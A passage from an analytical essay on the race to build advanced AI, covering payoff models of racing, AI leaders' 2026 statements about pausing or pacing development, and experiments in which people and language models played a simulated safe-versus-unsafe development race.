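In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating the risk as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test AI, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. This is a fair criticism of the two-firm example, but not of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms' choices determine the probability. Amodei's argument also gives developers a reason to compete, because if care affects the risk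 that much, it matters a great deal which developer wins.

### Why leaders want to win

The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thinks the heads of AI companies are driven by a sincere belief that the world would be best off if their own company won. He draws on a forthcoming book by Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. In Cowen's account, they worry about safety, but less than they worry about somebody else winning.

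Distrust can make a race worse for everyone in it. In the two-firm example with a prize of 100, a shared loss of 300 and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, if each leader thinks that safe AGI in the rival's hands would be as bad as winning would be good, each expects −60 from racing and −140 from staying out. Distrust therefore doubles the gain from joining, from 40 to 80, and lowers each firm's expected payoff from racing by 40, from −20 to −60.

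But a leader who distrusts rivals may also be very confident in their own company. Suppose instead that each leader puts the risk at 5 percent if their own firm wins and 20 percent if the rival does, and sees no other harm in losing. Winning is worth 80 and losing −60, so with even chances each expects +10. If the true risk is 20 percent whoever wins, the actual expected value for each is −20.

That race is as harmful as the original one, but the leaders race because they are overconfident, not because they knowingly accept an expected loss. Better information about the danger might change their minds. This is the belief behind Tan's saviour premium, and it could describe real developers better than the cutoff models do.

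Cowen recommends judging the leaders by how much computing power they buy, because it costs real money, and observes that this spending is intensifying despite talk of a pause. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little and many of the best models were open. It is now hard to deny that companies, at least, are racing.

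The spending is good evidence that no developer has slowed down alone. But we can't tell from it what the leaders expect from the race, because a leader who expects a payoff of +10 and one who expects −20 will both keep buying computers as long as their rivals do.

### Whether developers would slow down together

A leader's response to a proposed pause that binds every rival is a better test of whether they expect racing to have negative value. If the pause is worth 0, a leader who expects +10 from racing should refuse it, while one who expects −20 should accept it.

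Developers have made several offers of this kind in 2026, beginning in January with Hassabis and Amodei's remarks about pausing if every competitor did too. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is weaker evidence about the companies, since employees don't decide how fast their employers develop AI.

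In September, the four biggest labs all endorsed slower progress within nine hours of Amodei calling for it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but opposed a general pause.

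At the end of that month, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Of all these statements, this is the closest to a preference for the no-AGI baseline. But the alternative in it is a guaranteed loss of control, so a person could agree with it and still accept a 20 percent risk of losing control in exchange for a large enough prize.

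Most of the proposals are for slower or safer AI, not for stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls it reckless to build AI too fast, but adds that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Leaving it to authoritarian governments corresponds to the payoff from staying out of the race. His concern about lost benefits suggests that he values careful development well above a world without AGI.

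A leader with these views might expect to gain even from a full-speed race, as Gan's labs do. The developers' statements therefore support the claim that they are in a race they would like to slow down, but are weak evidence that the industry has passed a critical market size.

Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes leaders who admit that the technology could be catastrophic while they race to make it more powerful. In the cutoff models, a sincere leader would behave in this seemingly hypocritical way, and so would an insincere one whose company stood to gain from regulation. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

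Alexander argues that AI company leaders are sincere when they warn about the technology's danger. Researchers with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology, and in a 2017 interview he said he feared an arms race and hoped to get developers to cooperate.

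This is good evidence that the fear is real, though a leader who is afraid can still prefer the rule that best suits the company. Cowen thinks companies want to win the market, and he rejects the usual story that they want to control their regulator.

Alexander also retells a 2017 episode at OpenAI that the *New Yorker* reported. Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had hired, proposed a coalition of labs to prevent a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to the same questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Amodei later left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic.

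The models assume that each firm has a single view of the prize and the loss. At OpenAI, people who faced the same race weighed the two very differently, and a dispute that was partly about safety led to the creation of a new competitor. None of the models includes firms that form through a split in an existing one.

All these offers depend on what rivals do, so a company gives up nothing until its rivals accept. A company would give much stronger evidence by accepting a binding limit that made it lose its lead. The White House Accord set no limit on speed, so it did not test whether any company would do this.

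Others doubt that the test will come. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* suggests that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race and safety may be impossible to reconcile. If they are right, the cause could be that there is no way to enforce an agreement, or that some leaders don't really want one.

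### Races in the laboratory

In experiments, researchers don't have to guess at motives because they set the prize and the risk themselves. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited about 340 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately.

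The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players never knew which round would be the last. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level. Only a winner risked a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

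The table shows what a player could expect from a nine-round race if neither player ever changed their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, playing Unsafe every round is a bad idea unless the rival is reckless too. Playing Unsafe occasionally is still very tempting, because one Unsafe round out of nine is enough to beat a rival that always plays Safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one round carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the strategy is worth about 99.

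Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose Unsafe. Their attitude to risk, which the researchers had measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The rival's last choice mattered more. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

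Players also took more risks when they had fallen behind, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers had not planned to test either pattern before collecting the data, so both need confirming.

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported how seven language models played the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, human players had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

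The models also differed in how they reacted to the risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano chose it 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time on average, nearly the same as the human players, but responded much less to its rival. When Pham and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the state of the race, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

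The wording of the instructions often affected the models' choices more than the stakes did. When Pham and colleagues told a model that its company's executive was risk-seeking rather than risk-averse, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. This is another reason not to use language models as stand-ins for companies.

Neither experiment tests the mechanism behind the cutoffs, because in both only the winner can suffer a setback. A player can avoid a setback by letting a reckless rival win, whereas in the cutoff models losing gives no protection. A setback also takes only what the player has earned in the race, so nobody can end up worse off than if the race had never happened.

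A proper test would need a catastrophe that takes money both players already have, no matter who causes it, and a way for both to call off the race. If the models are right, larger losses from the catastrophe would hardly change whether players join a race their rival is sure to enter, but would make them much more willing to stay out when they expect the rival to stay out too.
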